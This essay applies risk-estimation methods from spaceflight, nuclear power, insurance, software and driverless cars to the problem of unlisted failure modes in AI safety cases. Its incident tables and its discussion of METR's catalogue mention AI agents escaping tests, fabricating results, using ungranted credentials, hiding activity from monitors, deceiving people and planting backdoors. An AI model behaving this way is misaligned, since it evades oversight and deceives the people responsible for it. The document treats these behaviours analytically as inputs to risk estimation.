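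The total also depends on how analysts count newly discovered mechanisms. Suppose a near-miss reveals mechanism D, which they put at 0.3% a year. If they treat D as one of the failures that the reserve was meant to cover, they move 0.3 points from the reserve to the known risk. The reserve falls from 2.0% to 1.7%, and the total stays at 2.5%. If they instead add D to the known risk and multiply again, the known risk is 0.8% and the total is 4.0%. Dezfuli and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2014 that counts newly discovered scenarios towards known risk and requires engineers to reduce that risk until it is back below the ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.2%, D alone would exceed it.

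### How quickly experience reduces the reserve

Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to the Shuttle and to each rocket family they examined. In each curve, total risk after n flights is proportional to e^(−0.018n), so it halves about every 40 flights. They attribute the similar pace to engineers' common policy of removing the cause of each surprise as soon as it appeared. After 125 flights, the curve falls to about a tenth of its starting value, which is roughly where the table allows a reserve of zero.

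On the fitted curve, the Shuttle's risk should have fallen by about 36% over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found no appreciable improvement in that period, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The risk instead fell in steps, mostly after accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the redesign after Challenger reduced it by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank because of a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80%. Experience reduces unknown risk only if people find the causes and fix them, and a change made for unrelated reasons can raise the risk again.

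### Does the ratio apply to AI?

The conditions in the table fit AI development fairly well on the surface, but several features of the data make any row a doubtful guide. A company that trains frontier AI models works with new technology in a competitive market, and its systems interact in ways that its engineers do not fully understand. Those conditions would put it in the second row for a ratio of two, or in the row for a ratio of four if the company gives schedule and cost as much weight as safety.

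The first is that the data come primarily from the space programme, as Benjamin and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2016 journal version. A rocket launch has a definite start and end and an agreed definition of failure. The same design flies repeatedly, so analysts can compare the tenth launch with the hundredth. Nothing comparable exists for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and could take many forms.

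The ratios also combine failure modes that analysts underestimated with ones they missed entirely. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that both Shuttle accidents came from underestimated failure modes, and suggest that engineers had largely removed the unknown ones before the first flight. The Shuttle's ratio therefore shows how badly analysts can misjudge dangers they know about. A developer that raises its estimates for pathways A, B and C after a near-miss, then adds a reserve based on the Shuttle's ratio, may count some of the same risk twice. The reactor accidents are better evidence about missing failure modes, but there are only two of them.

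The table also assumes that the estimate of known risk is consistent with full-scope models of similar systems that have long operating records. No AI developer can meet this condition yet, because no similar system has such a record. Benjamin and colleagues warn that the table's multiples do not apply to a limited analysis that knowingly neglects important sources of risk. If the developer's 0.5% is closer in quality to the 1982 judgment about the Shuttle than to a modern reactor study, a ratio of four could be far too low. It could also be too high if cautious analysts exaggerated the risk from the three listed pathways.

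It is also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI system. If each of OpenAI's test runs in July 2026 counted as one, the reserve would have fallen to zero almost at once, in the same week as the attack on Hugging Face. The table also applies only to repeated use of the same or an equivalent system, and developers keep replacing their models. It would be more reasonable to restart the count with each new model and reduce the reserve only for abilities and uses that have stayed the same.

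These objections make the ratio of four a weak estimate for AI, but it is still useful for testing a safety case. The hypothetical developer's limit leaves room for a reserve ratio of one, and in spaceflight even thorough analyses of new systems often missed more risk than that reserve would cover.

### Working backwards from the total

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start with a belief about the total risk that does not come from the list of pathways, then work out how much of that risk the list fails to explain. For example, launch vehicle failure rates have historically levelled off at about 1 in 200. If a risk model gives a new rocket a 1 in 5,000 chance of failure, an engineer has good reason to think the model is incomplete.

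Suppose known and unknown causes act independently. The system survives only if neither causes a failure, so with T for the total risk, K for the known risk and U for the unknown risk,

1 − T = (1 − K) × (1 − U)

and therefore

U = (T − K) ÷ (1 − K)

If the developer had outside reasons to believe its total risk was 2% a year, the unknown risk would be (0.02 − 0.005) ÷ 0.995, or about 1.51%. The completeness factor, K ÷ T, would be 0.25. If the outside evidence suggested a total of only 0.3%, the formula would give a negative probability, which would show that the two sources conflict.

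Everett and Dezfuli replace these single numbers with distributions to express their uncertainty. In their main example, the known risk has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the total risk has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, the unknown risk had a mean of 23% and a standard deviation of 7 points.

Everett and Dezfuli's simulation assumed that the known and unknown risks rise and fall together perfectly. Even if known and unknown causes never trigger each other, poor management could make both more likely, so learning that the known risk is high would be a reason to raise the estimate of the unknown risk. The assumption also makes the mathematics easier. Everett and Dezfuli acknowledge that one could argue for independence instead. The choice matters after a near-miss, because evidence about unlisted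 failures affects the listed estimates only if there is some such link between the two.

In a second step, Everett and Dezfuli used the risk model's result to update the belief about the total risk, which requires an estimate of how complete such models usually are. With a completeness factor that had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of the belief rose from 30% to 32%, and its standard deviation fell from 10 points to about 8. According to their conference slides, they chose 0.3 because it roughly matched NASA's guidelines for new systems built under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Shuttle. In an illustration from the slides, the risk appears acceptable with very high confidence based on the risk model alone, but the updated total is probably unacceptable.

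The belief about total risk hardly changed because the two inputs already agreed. If a known risk of 10% makes up 30% of the total, the total is 33%, close to the 30% assumed at the start. The example shows how the calculation works, but little about what happens when the inputs disagree. If engineers also base their belief about the total on the Shuttle's history, they count the same experience twice.

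For AI, the hardest part would be the belief about the total. There are four obvious places to look for it:

- **The record so far.** Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, at the 95% level, only yearly risks above about 26%, which is no help to a developer with a 1% limit.
- **Expert judgment.** Specialists can give a figure for the total, but it is independent of the list only if they have not taken their view of the danger from the same reports and the same imagined pathways.
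- **Other technologies.** Rockets, reactors and driverless cars have very different failure rates, so the choice of comparison would largely decide the answer.
- **Near-misses.** An analyst could multiply their yearly rate by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. One near-miss a year and a 2% chance would give 2% a year, but nobody has measured the second number.

Everett and Dezfuli do not think the need for a prior belief is a serious obstacle. They argue that somebody with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This is reasonable for a new rocket, which usually resembles earlier ones. It does not hold for the developer, who has good grounds to suspect unknown causes after the near-miss through mechanism D but still has no figure for the total.

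### Reserves in insurance and banking

Insurers and banks hold money against gaps in their models, and their regulators expect them to. Under Solvency II, the European rules for insurers that took effect in 2016, an insurer must estimate the average cost of its future claims across all possible outcomes, including kinds of loss missing from its past claims. Actuaries call the amount added for these missing losses an allowance for "events not in data".

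One way to size this allowance is to describe possible events, such as a new type of industrial disease, and multiply the probability of each by its cost. Another is to assume that past claims are only part of a wider distribution. Suppose claims follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of large losses, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. If the data contain nothing above the curve's 99th percentile, the true average is about 9% higher than the average of the data. If they contain nothing above the 95th percentile, it is about 28% higher. The second method needs data on many ordinary claims, and its accuracy depends on how well the assumed curve fits the true distribution.

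Banks face a similar problem with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as in 1% of ten-day periods. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own VaR models to identify "risks not in VaR" and hold extra capital for them. If a bank has enough data, it calculates the missing risk in much the same way as the rest. If not, it imagines a severe market movement, works out the loss, and holds at least that much capital.

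The bank's method covers known omissions, since somebody must name a risk before calculating the loss from it. An AI developer could do the same for a danger its risk model leaves out, for example by asking how much worse each pathway would be if all its agents could communicate. The insurer's method comes closer to covering unknown events, but it extrapolates from many small losses to a few large ones of a similar kind. AI incidents are too few and too varied to extrapolate from in this way, although counting how often new kinds appear may be more useful.

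Financial reserves also differ in purpose, because they pay for losses after they happen. A reserve of probability can only lead a decision-maker to stop, add safeguards or knowingly accept a higher risk.

Among AI developers, Anthropic comes closest to publishing such a reserve, by rating the risk of harm through unlisted pathways as "low". Readers cannot subtract a verbal rating from a risk limit or check whether it should have risen after July. A regulator that required a safety margin would also have to decide how large it should be. Until AI has its own record, a developer could at least state which row of NASA's table it thinks it belongs in, so that outsiders could challenge its claims about time pressure and management as well as its probabilities.

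## What does one new kind of failure say about how many remain?

The near-miss through mechanism D was the first failure of its kind in the hypothetical developer's records. Statisticians can estimate the probability that the next incident will also be of a new kind, which they call the missing mass. They need only a record of past incidents sorted by kind, not a list of what might go wrong. Software engineers have a related formula for systems whose developers fix each fault as it appears, and driverless-car engineers can track the rate of surprises directly. The arithmetic is easy, but the results are very uncertain when the record is as short as an AI developer's.

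### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the developer has recorded 12 incidents in two years and sorted them into seven kinds.

| Kind of incident | Times seen |
|---|---|
| A single agent breaks out of a test | 3 |
| An agent fabricates results | 3 |
| An agent uses credentials that nobody gave it | 2 |
| Agents pool their discoveries (mechanism D) | 1 |
| An agent hides its activity from a monitor | 1 |
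| An agent deceives an outsider | 1 |
| An agent plants a backdoor in code | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once, N₁, divided by the number of incidents, n:

missing mass ≈ N₁ ÷ n = 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 33%

*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) traces the formula to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code in the Second World War. I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 but later forgot Turing's simple demonstration of why it works, which nobody else recorded.

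One way to see why the estimate works is to compare each incident with the other eleven. Four of the twelve are of a kind that appears nowhere else in the record, so a third of the incidents would have been new to somebody who had seen only the rest. The estimate assumes that the next incident has the same chance of being new. On average, it is slightly too high, because the next incident will follow twelve others instead of eleven.

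The near-miss raised the estimate only modestly, from 27% to 33%. The earlier figure came from eleven incidents, with three kinds of failure seen exactly once. The estimate rose because the twelfth incident came through D. If it had been another break-out by a single agent, the estimate would have fallen to 25%.

The risk model may already include a kind of failure that nobody has seen. Suppose the developer's model had described three of the four single-occurrence kinds before they happened, and lacked only D. By the same reasoning, the probability that the next incident will come through a mechanism neither seen nor listed would be 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. This probability is more relevant to judging the list than the probability that the next incident will be of an unseen kind.

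### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends heavily on how the analysts sort the incidents. The next table uses the same 12 incidents throughout.

| How the analysts sort them | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly: unauthorised access, deception, sabotage | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| As in the first table | 7 | 4 | 33% |
| Narrowly: by the route or target as well | 11 | 10 | 83% |

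A team that wants a reassuringly low estimate can get one by merging categories of failure. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) makes this choice explicit by replacing categories with a distance. The analyst picks a distance r and calculates the share of observations that are further than r from all the others. A larger r gives a lower estimate. To apply this to AI incidents, someone would still have to decide how to measure the distance between different kinds of incident, such as a break-out and a lie.

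A practical rule is to count two incidents as the same kind if the same repair would have stopped both. By this rule, a breakout by one agent and a breakout by a cooperating group are different kinds, because they need different repairs. The developer should settle the rule before the next incident, while nobody yet knows which sorting will look better.

One incident can involve several mechanisms, as the attack on Hugging Face did. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) adapts the method to observations with several features. The analyst then counts mechanisms instead of incidents and estimates the expected number of new mechanisms in the next incident, which can be more than one.

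The estimate also depends on what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined that attack. If the developer's near-miss through D had involved 700 agents and the analysts had counted each one as an incident, D would no longer be a kind seen once, and the estimate would be 3 ÷ 711, or 0.4%. Counting each agent separately would be a mistake because the method assumes that incidents are independent, and agents that recruit one another don't act independently.

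### How uncertain the estimate is

Chang and colleagues compare several methods for calculating a 95% confidence interval for the estimate. One uses the normal distribution and a standard error of √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The developer has seen one such kind, so the standard error is √6 ÷ 12, or about 20 percentage points, and the interval is 0% to 73%. A method based on the Poisson distribution gives 9% to 85%. For the 8% estimate that counts only unlisted mechanisms, the Poisson interval is 0.2% to 46%.

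These intervals are approximations that work best in large samples. An older method is valid for any distribution of kinds, but Chang and colleagues point out that it gives no useful information until the sample is well above 5,000.

The developer needs more data, because a better formula would not help much. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.61 ÷ n, and that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25 ÷ n. With 12 incidents, these correspond to typical errors of about 23 and 14 percentage points. If new incidents kept the same pattern of repeats, narrowing the normal interval to 10 points either side would take about 190 of them.

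Even with a very long record, a small missing mass is hard to estimate accurately. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can reliably keep the error small relative to the missing mass without some assumption about how the probabilities of the kinds are distributed. An estimate of 0.1% could therefore be wrong by a large factor, which matters when the failures are catastrophes.

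### A bound from software engineering

The Good-Turing estimate assumes the recorded failures come from an unchanging process in which the same kinds recur. A developer that fixes every fault the first time it appears breaks this assumption. No kind is ever seen twice, so the estimate stays at 100% however few faults remain.

Bishop and Bloomfield derived a bound for this situation in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They assume that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, that engineers fix it as soon as it causes a failure, and that fixing one fault does not change the others.

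A fault with rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of staying hidden for a time T. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T is therefore

λ × e^(−λT)

This is small for frequent faults, which have almost certainly come to light, and small for very rare ones. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

e^(−λT) × (1 − λT) = 0, so λ = 1 ÷ T

At that rate, the contribution is 1 ÷ (eT). If the system started with N faults, the expected failure rate after T is at most

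N ÷ (eT)

With 10 faults and two years of use, the bound is 10 ÷ (2.718 × 2), or 1.84 failures a year. In this worst case, each fault causes a failure once in two years on average, and about 3.7 of the ten are still hidden. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the theory to the probability of a further period without failure. Under the same assumptions and with independent faults, the chance of at least one failure in the third year could be as high as 80%.

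The bound is inversely proportional to time, so the developer would need 37 years of use to bring it down to one failure in ten years. Two quiet years therefore guarantee very little, though the actual rate may be lower than the bound. If the ten faults had rates spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over five orders of magnitude, the expected rate after two years would be about 0.43 failures a year, less than a quarter of the bound.

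Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against several sets of data. In an experiment with three versions of a program, which had 31 distinct faults between them, most times to failure were longer than the bound's minimum. The worst exception was a fault introduced by a correction. For a telephone switch, the average time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. It dropped late in the record, apparently because newly installed switches exercised the software in different ways.

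AI developers have difficulty estimating N, the number of faults, and the bound grows in direct proportion to it. Software engineers can estimate N from the size of a program. For the telephone switch, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed 50% more faults than engineers had already found. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying that an AI system has ten possible failure modes left rather than a thousand. Bishop and Bloomfield also note that with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, testing and fixing would not reduce the failure rate at all.

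The bound and the Good-Turing estimate both concern the rate at which hidden kinds will appear. In two years, the developer has seen four kinds exactly once each, so the Good-Turing estimate is two new kinds a year. This is slightly above 1.84, the maximum rate if there were ten faults initially. With only four such kinds, the difference is too small to show that there were more than ten faults.

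### Surprises in driverless-car testing

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, proposes tracking the rate of new failures directly. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), he defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the designers didn't know about. An ordinary software bug is not a surprise, because the engineers knew what the car should do and made a mistake. When a test driver has to take over from the computer, the takeover should count only if it reveals a surprise.

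Koopman argues that if surprises arrive every hour in testing, they will probably continue at about that rate just after deployment. A long period without surprises is reassuring only if people are looking for them, so he wants companies to investigate near-misses and odd but harmless behaviour. A rising rate of surprises can mean that the system has become worse at handling novelty or that its surroundings have changed.

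On its own, a record without surprises is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a company sees no surprises in 100,000 hours of testing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 33,000 hours at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have a surprise every three or four days.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a driving system works as built but cannot cope with its environment. It sorts scenarios into four classes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). Manufacturers must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, which engineers often call "unknown unsafe", is acceptably low. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the standard's diagram of the classes shows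 the number of scenarios in each, which is not the same as their risk. A company could find and fix hundreds of minor scenarios while the few deadly ones remained unknown.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the statistical test for an emergency braking system that may brake for no reason. The standard's suggested limit for false braking is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, taken from traffic statistics. If that rate were one per million kilometres (an invented figure), and false braking followed a Poisson distribution, a test fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without any false braking to show with 95% confidence that the system met the limit.

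This kind of test has an advantage over any list because the cars meet scenarios on the road that nobody thought to list. But at higher levels of automation, the required driving distance becomes infeasible. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for shortening the test and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Koopman's more basic worry is how surprises are distributed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that driving a car and fixing each failure could fall short if there is a "heavy tail", a very large number of individually rare events. In an invented example, a car meets one surprise every 1,000 hours, and engineers fix each kind when they first see it. If there are ten kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 hours, then 50,000 hours of testing should cut the rate by more than 99%. If there are a million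 kinds, each occurring once in a billion hours, the same testing finds about 50 of them and cuts the rate by 0.005%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios could be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggested that the car was safe.

More recently, Koopman has argued in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxi companies have in effect accepted this, because they rely on remote human assistants when a car is unsure what to do. That safeguard doesn't require anyone to predict the situation, but the car must detect that it needs help, a problem Koopman considers far from solved.

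### The 44 incidents METR collected

The obvious AI data to try these methods on are the 44 incidents listed so far in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. A Good-Turing estimate needs the number of kinds of failure seen only once, but the catalogue page does not provide enough information to count them. METR scores each incident by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, and does not sort incidents by mechanism. The Decoder mentions several types of behaviour, including escaping test environments, gaining extra system privileges and fabricating results, but gives no counts. These types also overlap, since 25 of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception.

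Sorting all the incidents by mechanism would require the incident database in the appendix to METR's report, and the estimate would still be very uncertain. If 11 mechanisms appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 25%, with a Poisson interval from 12% to 45%.

The way METR collected the incidents is a bigger problem. Eighteen came from its own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting. Interesting cases are more likely to be unusual. Suppose 10 of 100 cheating solutions were one of a kind and the other 90 fell into two common kinds. The correct estimate would be 10%. If a reviewer kept all 10 one-of-a-kind solutions and four of each common kind, the estimate would be 10 ÷ 18, or 56%.

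Another 24 incidents came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies shared the last two anonymously. The bias in these incidents could run in either direction, depending on what companies chose to describe. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. It found no agent that had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, but such an agent would also be among the least likely to appear in the catalogue.

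*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect accidents and near-misses in enough detail for statistical analysis. A similar system for AI would make the sample less selective, but the sample would still contain only failures that somebody noticed. The Good-Turing estimate would therefore apply only to kinds of failure that people can notice.

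### Changing models and failed fixes

AI developers also keep changing the system that produces the incidents, a problem that better reporting would not solve. Koopman (2025) similarly argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each update to a car's software, and each change in the environment, can invalidate earlier experience. If the developer released a new model with ten hidden faults and counted only the time since its release, the Bishop and Bloomfield bound after three months would be 14.7 failures a year. Carrying over the full two years would give a bound of 1.84, but this assumes that the new model fails in the same ways as the old one.

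Bishop and Bloomfield expected the bound to rise each time people used the software in a new way, then to hold again once people had explored every way of using it. This is plausible for a telephone switch, but people may never finish exploring the uses of an AI model that gains new abilities with each version.

They also allowed for poor diagnosis. If a fault must cause d failures before engineers fix it, the bound becomes N × d ÷ (eT). With three failures per fault, the developer's bound rises from 1.84 a year to 5.5. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 failed in this way. Retraining can fail too. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses.

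Retraining an AI model also undermines the assumption that fixing one fault leaves the others unchanged. A programmer who corrects a line of code usually knows which functions use it, but retraining a model may change the rates of many unrelated failures and may make some hidden ones more frequent. Bishop and Bloomfield treat a fault introduced by a correction as one more fault, with its time measured from the correction. This works if corrections introduce few faults.

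These methods estimate how often new kinds of incident will appear, but not how severe they will be, so the developer still doesn't know the chance that one becomes a catastrophe.

Even a few incidents can test a strong claim of completeness. Suppose the developer had said that its risk model contained the mechanisms behind 99% of incidents. If that were true, and the incidents were independent, the chance that at least one of 12 incidents would come through an unlisted mechanism would be about 11%, so the near-miss through D is only mild evidence against the claim. If a second of the 12 had also come through an unlisted mechanism, the claim would be very hard to defend, because the chance of at least two would be about 0.6%.

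## In past cases, was adding the missing mechanism enough?

Adding pathway D to the developer's list closes the gap that the near-miss revealed. Engineers working on reactors, spacecraft and driverless cars have made similar fixes, and some of these are old enough that later events have tested them. The fixes usually helped, but several were too narrow because they dealt only with the event that prompted them.

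### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for draughts around a temporary polyurethane foam cable seal. The foam caught fire, and the fire damaged about 1,600 cables. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of a second, according to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The water in the first reactor fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. Operators lowered the pressure and used a makeshift set of pumps to keep the core cool. Reactors have duplicate sets of safety equipment so that one still works if the other fails, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that nobody had expected a fire to damage both.

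The Reactor Safety Study was still in draft at the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final study, explains that the study team had considered large electrical fires but left them out of its calculations. The team had judged that such fires were unlikely to start, that firefighters would contain them, and that the separation between cables would probably prevent a large release of radioactivity. Fire was therefore a known danger that the team had dismissed, but the model lacked a pathway in which one fire disabled both sets of equipment.

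After the fire, the team calculated how close the reactor had come to a core melt. The most dangerous period began about five and a half hours in, when the operators lost control of the relief valves they were using to lower the pressure. To keep the fuel covered, they would have needed at least one of four repairs or workarounds to succeed within about two hours. The team estimated that the four had a 40%, 30%, 40% and 6% chance of failing, which gives the chance that all of them would fail:

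0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.06 ≈ 0.003

There had been one such fire in about 200 reactor-years, so the team estimated the frequency of fires at 1 in 200 per reactor per year. The yearly chance of a core melt from fire was then about 10 in a million per reactor, or about 20% of the chance from all other causes. When the team lengthened or shortened the assumed repair times by a factor of 1.5, the result ranged from 2 to 50 in a million. The team concluded that the fire did not affect the validity of the overall study, because the extra risk fell within the existing range of uncertainty.

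This calculation relied on the kind of assumption that the fire had just discredited. Multiplying the four figures is correct only if the repairs fail independently, but all four depended on the same staff in the same burning plant. The team argued that enough people were available to work in several places at once. If the other three repairs instead always failed when the most reliable one did, the chance of all four failing would be 6%. The yearly risk from fire would then be 3 in 10,000, six times the study's figure for all other causes.

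The frequency of fires was also uncertain. One fire in 200 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate between about 1 in 36 and 1 in 7,900 per reactor-year. The team did not vary the fire rate in its sensitivity tests. It acknowledged that its result might have limited application because it had analysed only the sequence of events that actually occurred, and it recommended collecting data on fires and developing a proper risk model for them.

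### What later fire studies found

About 15 years later, the NRC reassessed five plants in a study called NUREG-1150, including the two that the Reactor Safety Study had examined, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that compares the results, found that at both of these plants the risk of core damage from fires and earthquakes was comparable to the risk from internal causes, such as random equipment failures. The mean estimate for fire was about 11 in a million a year at Surry and 20 in a million at Peach Bottom. At Peach Bottom, that was more than four times the estimate for internal causes, about 4.5 in a million.

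These estimates are close to the 1 in 100,000 that the Reactor Safety Study had added, but the conclusion that fire was a minor contributor did not hold up. By 1990, better equipment, procedures and methods of analysis had lowered the estimates for internal causes, so fire made up a larger share of the total.

The agreement may also make the 1975 estimate look better than it was. After Browns Ferry, new rules required plants to improve their fire protection. If the risk was still 1 or 2 in 100,000 after those improvements, it was probably higher before them. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, later compiled fire studies from many plants. About a third reported more risk from fire than from internal causes, though EPRI cautioned against general conclusions because the studies' assumptions differed.

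The main fire danger at Surry was in the emergency switchgear room, whereas the Browns Ferry fire started in the room where cables from the control room spread out. A fire in Surry's switchgear room could damage the cables for two groups of cooling pumps. Seals on the reactor's main coolant pumps could then fail and let water escape. The fire could lead to core damage without any further random failure, while the 1975 calculation required four repairs to fail. An analyst who added only the Browns Ferry sequence would have missed this danger.

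In 1975, analysts had barely recognised that pump seals could fail. Including these failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. The estimated total risk from internal causes still fell, mainly because the plant had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could help the other. Adding fire to the study had not revealed that it omitted pump-seal failures, or the control-room problems that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

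### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found cracks in three of the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through one of them, probably for six to eight years, and had eaten a cavity in the steel lid. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres), only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressure. The US Government Accountability Office called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

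There had been warning signs. In 1999, staff had to clean deposits off the air coolers nine times, after several years when no cleaning was needed. The company saw a reddish-brown discolouration but thought the coolers were corroding. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company later acknowledged it had recognised each problem but not what they meant together.

The plant stayed shut, and later that year its owner found two more faults. Paint and other debris could have clogged the sump, the basin from which pumps recirculate water after a leak. Debris in the water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The pump fault and some of the unsuitable paint dated from the plant's construction. These faults would have mattered most after a large leak, which the corrosion had made far more likely.

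The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the combined effect of the three faults over the year before the discovery. The NRC's standard model of the plant already included leaks of every size, but at frequencies suited to an undamaged vessel. To estimate the frequencies for the damaged vessel, analysts combined experts' judgments about the cavity with calculations of how it could grow and when the lining would burst.

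| Size of leak | Yearly chance in the standard model | Yearly chance with the damage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 2,000 | 17% | 340 times |
| Medium | 1 in 25,000 | 1.5% | 375 times |
| Large | 1 in 200,000 | 3% | 6,000 times |

The three faults together added about 6 chances in 1,000 of core damage over the year, six times the level at which the NRC calls an event a "significant precursor" to an accident. In the most likely route to core damage, a large leak occurs (3%), the sump clogs (20%), and the flow is not restored (80%). Multiplying these probabilities gives just under 5 in 1,000. The estimate depended heavily on how the sump would behave, and sensitivity tests produced results as high as several percent.

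Analyzing each fault separately would have missed most of the danger from the sump and the pumps. With normal leak frequencies, the best estimate of the risk from the sump fault alone was a few in a million, and the pump fault added about as much.

The standard model also badly underestimated a risk it already included, putting the chance that the sump would fail at 1 in 20,000. An existing NRC research programme on clogged sumps suggested that the chance at Davis-Besse was about 60% after a large pipe break, even without the unsuitable paint. Adding only corrosion to the model would have left the 1 in 20,000 unchanged, because the corrosion was not evidence about the sump.

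The increases in the table describe one damaged vessel and are far too large to apply to every plant. If a vessel were in that condition for one reactor-year in 3,000, this would add 0.03 ÷ 3,000, or 10 in a million, to the average yearly frequency of large leaks. The average would only triple, from 5 to 15 in a million, even though the mechanism is extremely dangerous where it occurs.

The NRC afterwards ordered regular inspections of vessel lids, and many plants replaced theirs. In 2010, inspectors checking for cracks found new ones in the nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement lid, before leaks had seriously damaged the steel.

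### Debris and the Space Shuttle

*Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy review, contrasts the damage at Davis-Besse, which was nearly the first of its kind, with the debris damage that Shuttle managers had seen many times. In hindsight, earlier foam strikes and O-ring failures were obvious predictors of the two Shuttle accidents.

In December 1988, debris hit the Shuttle Atlantis during the launch of mission STS-27, damaging more than 700 places on its heat-resistant tiles and knocking one tile off completely. A metal plate under the missing tile probably prevented the heat of re-entry from burning through. The debris was insulation from the nose of a booster rocket, whereas the debris that later destroyed Columbia was foam from the external fuel tank. Both materials posed the same broader danger, that something would fall off during launch and damage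 the heat shield.

In October 2002, on Shuttle flight STS-112, foam came off a ramp near the struts that joined the fuel tank to the orbiter and dented a metal ring at the base of a booster. NASA's managers asked for an investigation but did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have put more pressure on them to resolve it before flying again. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's wing. The orbiter broke up on its return, and its crew of seven died.

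The investigators identified six earlier flights that had lost foam from that ramp, and all six returned safely. This record was little reassurance, because even if each loss of foam had a 39% chance of destroying the Shuttle, six safe returns in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

Investigators also judged NASA's tools for predicting damage inadequate. Massie and Morris recount in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm* that tests after the accident showed foam could punch a 16-by-17-inch hole in the wing's leading edge. Experts had not considered such a hole credible before the accident. The wing's material was tougher than its specification required, but the blow was much harder than engineers had expected. Foam was therefore an underestimated failure mode, which helps explain why the Shuttle's estimated risk was several times higher in hindsight.

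NASA removed the ramp that had shed the foam. When flights resumed in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different ramp on the tank and narrowly missed the orbiter. NASA had considered that ramp before the flight and decided to leave it in place. It stopped launches again for almost a year and removed the second ramp too. The first repair had worked, but foam could also come off a part of the tank that the repair didn't cover.

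### Two robotaxi failures

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had treated pulling over as a safe response to this kind of collision and had not allowed for a person trapped under the car.

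Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash. It estimated in its recall filing that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and five a year.

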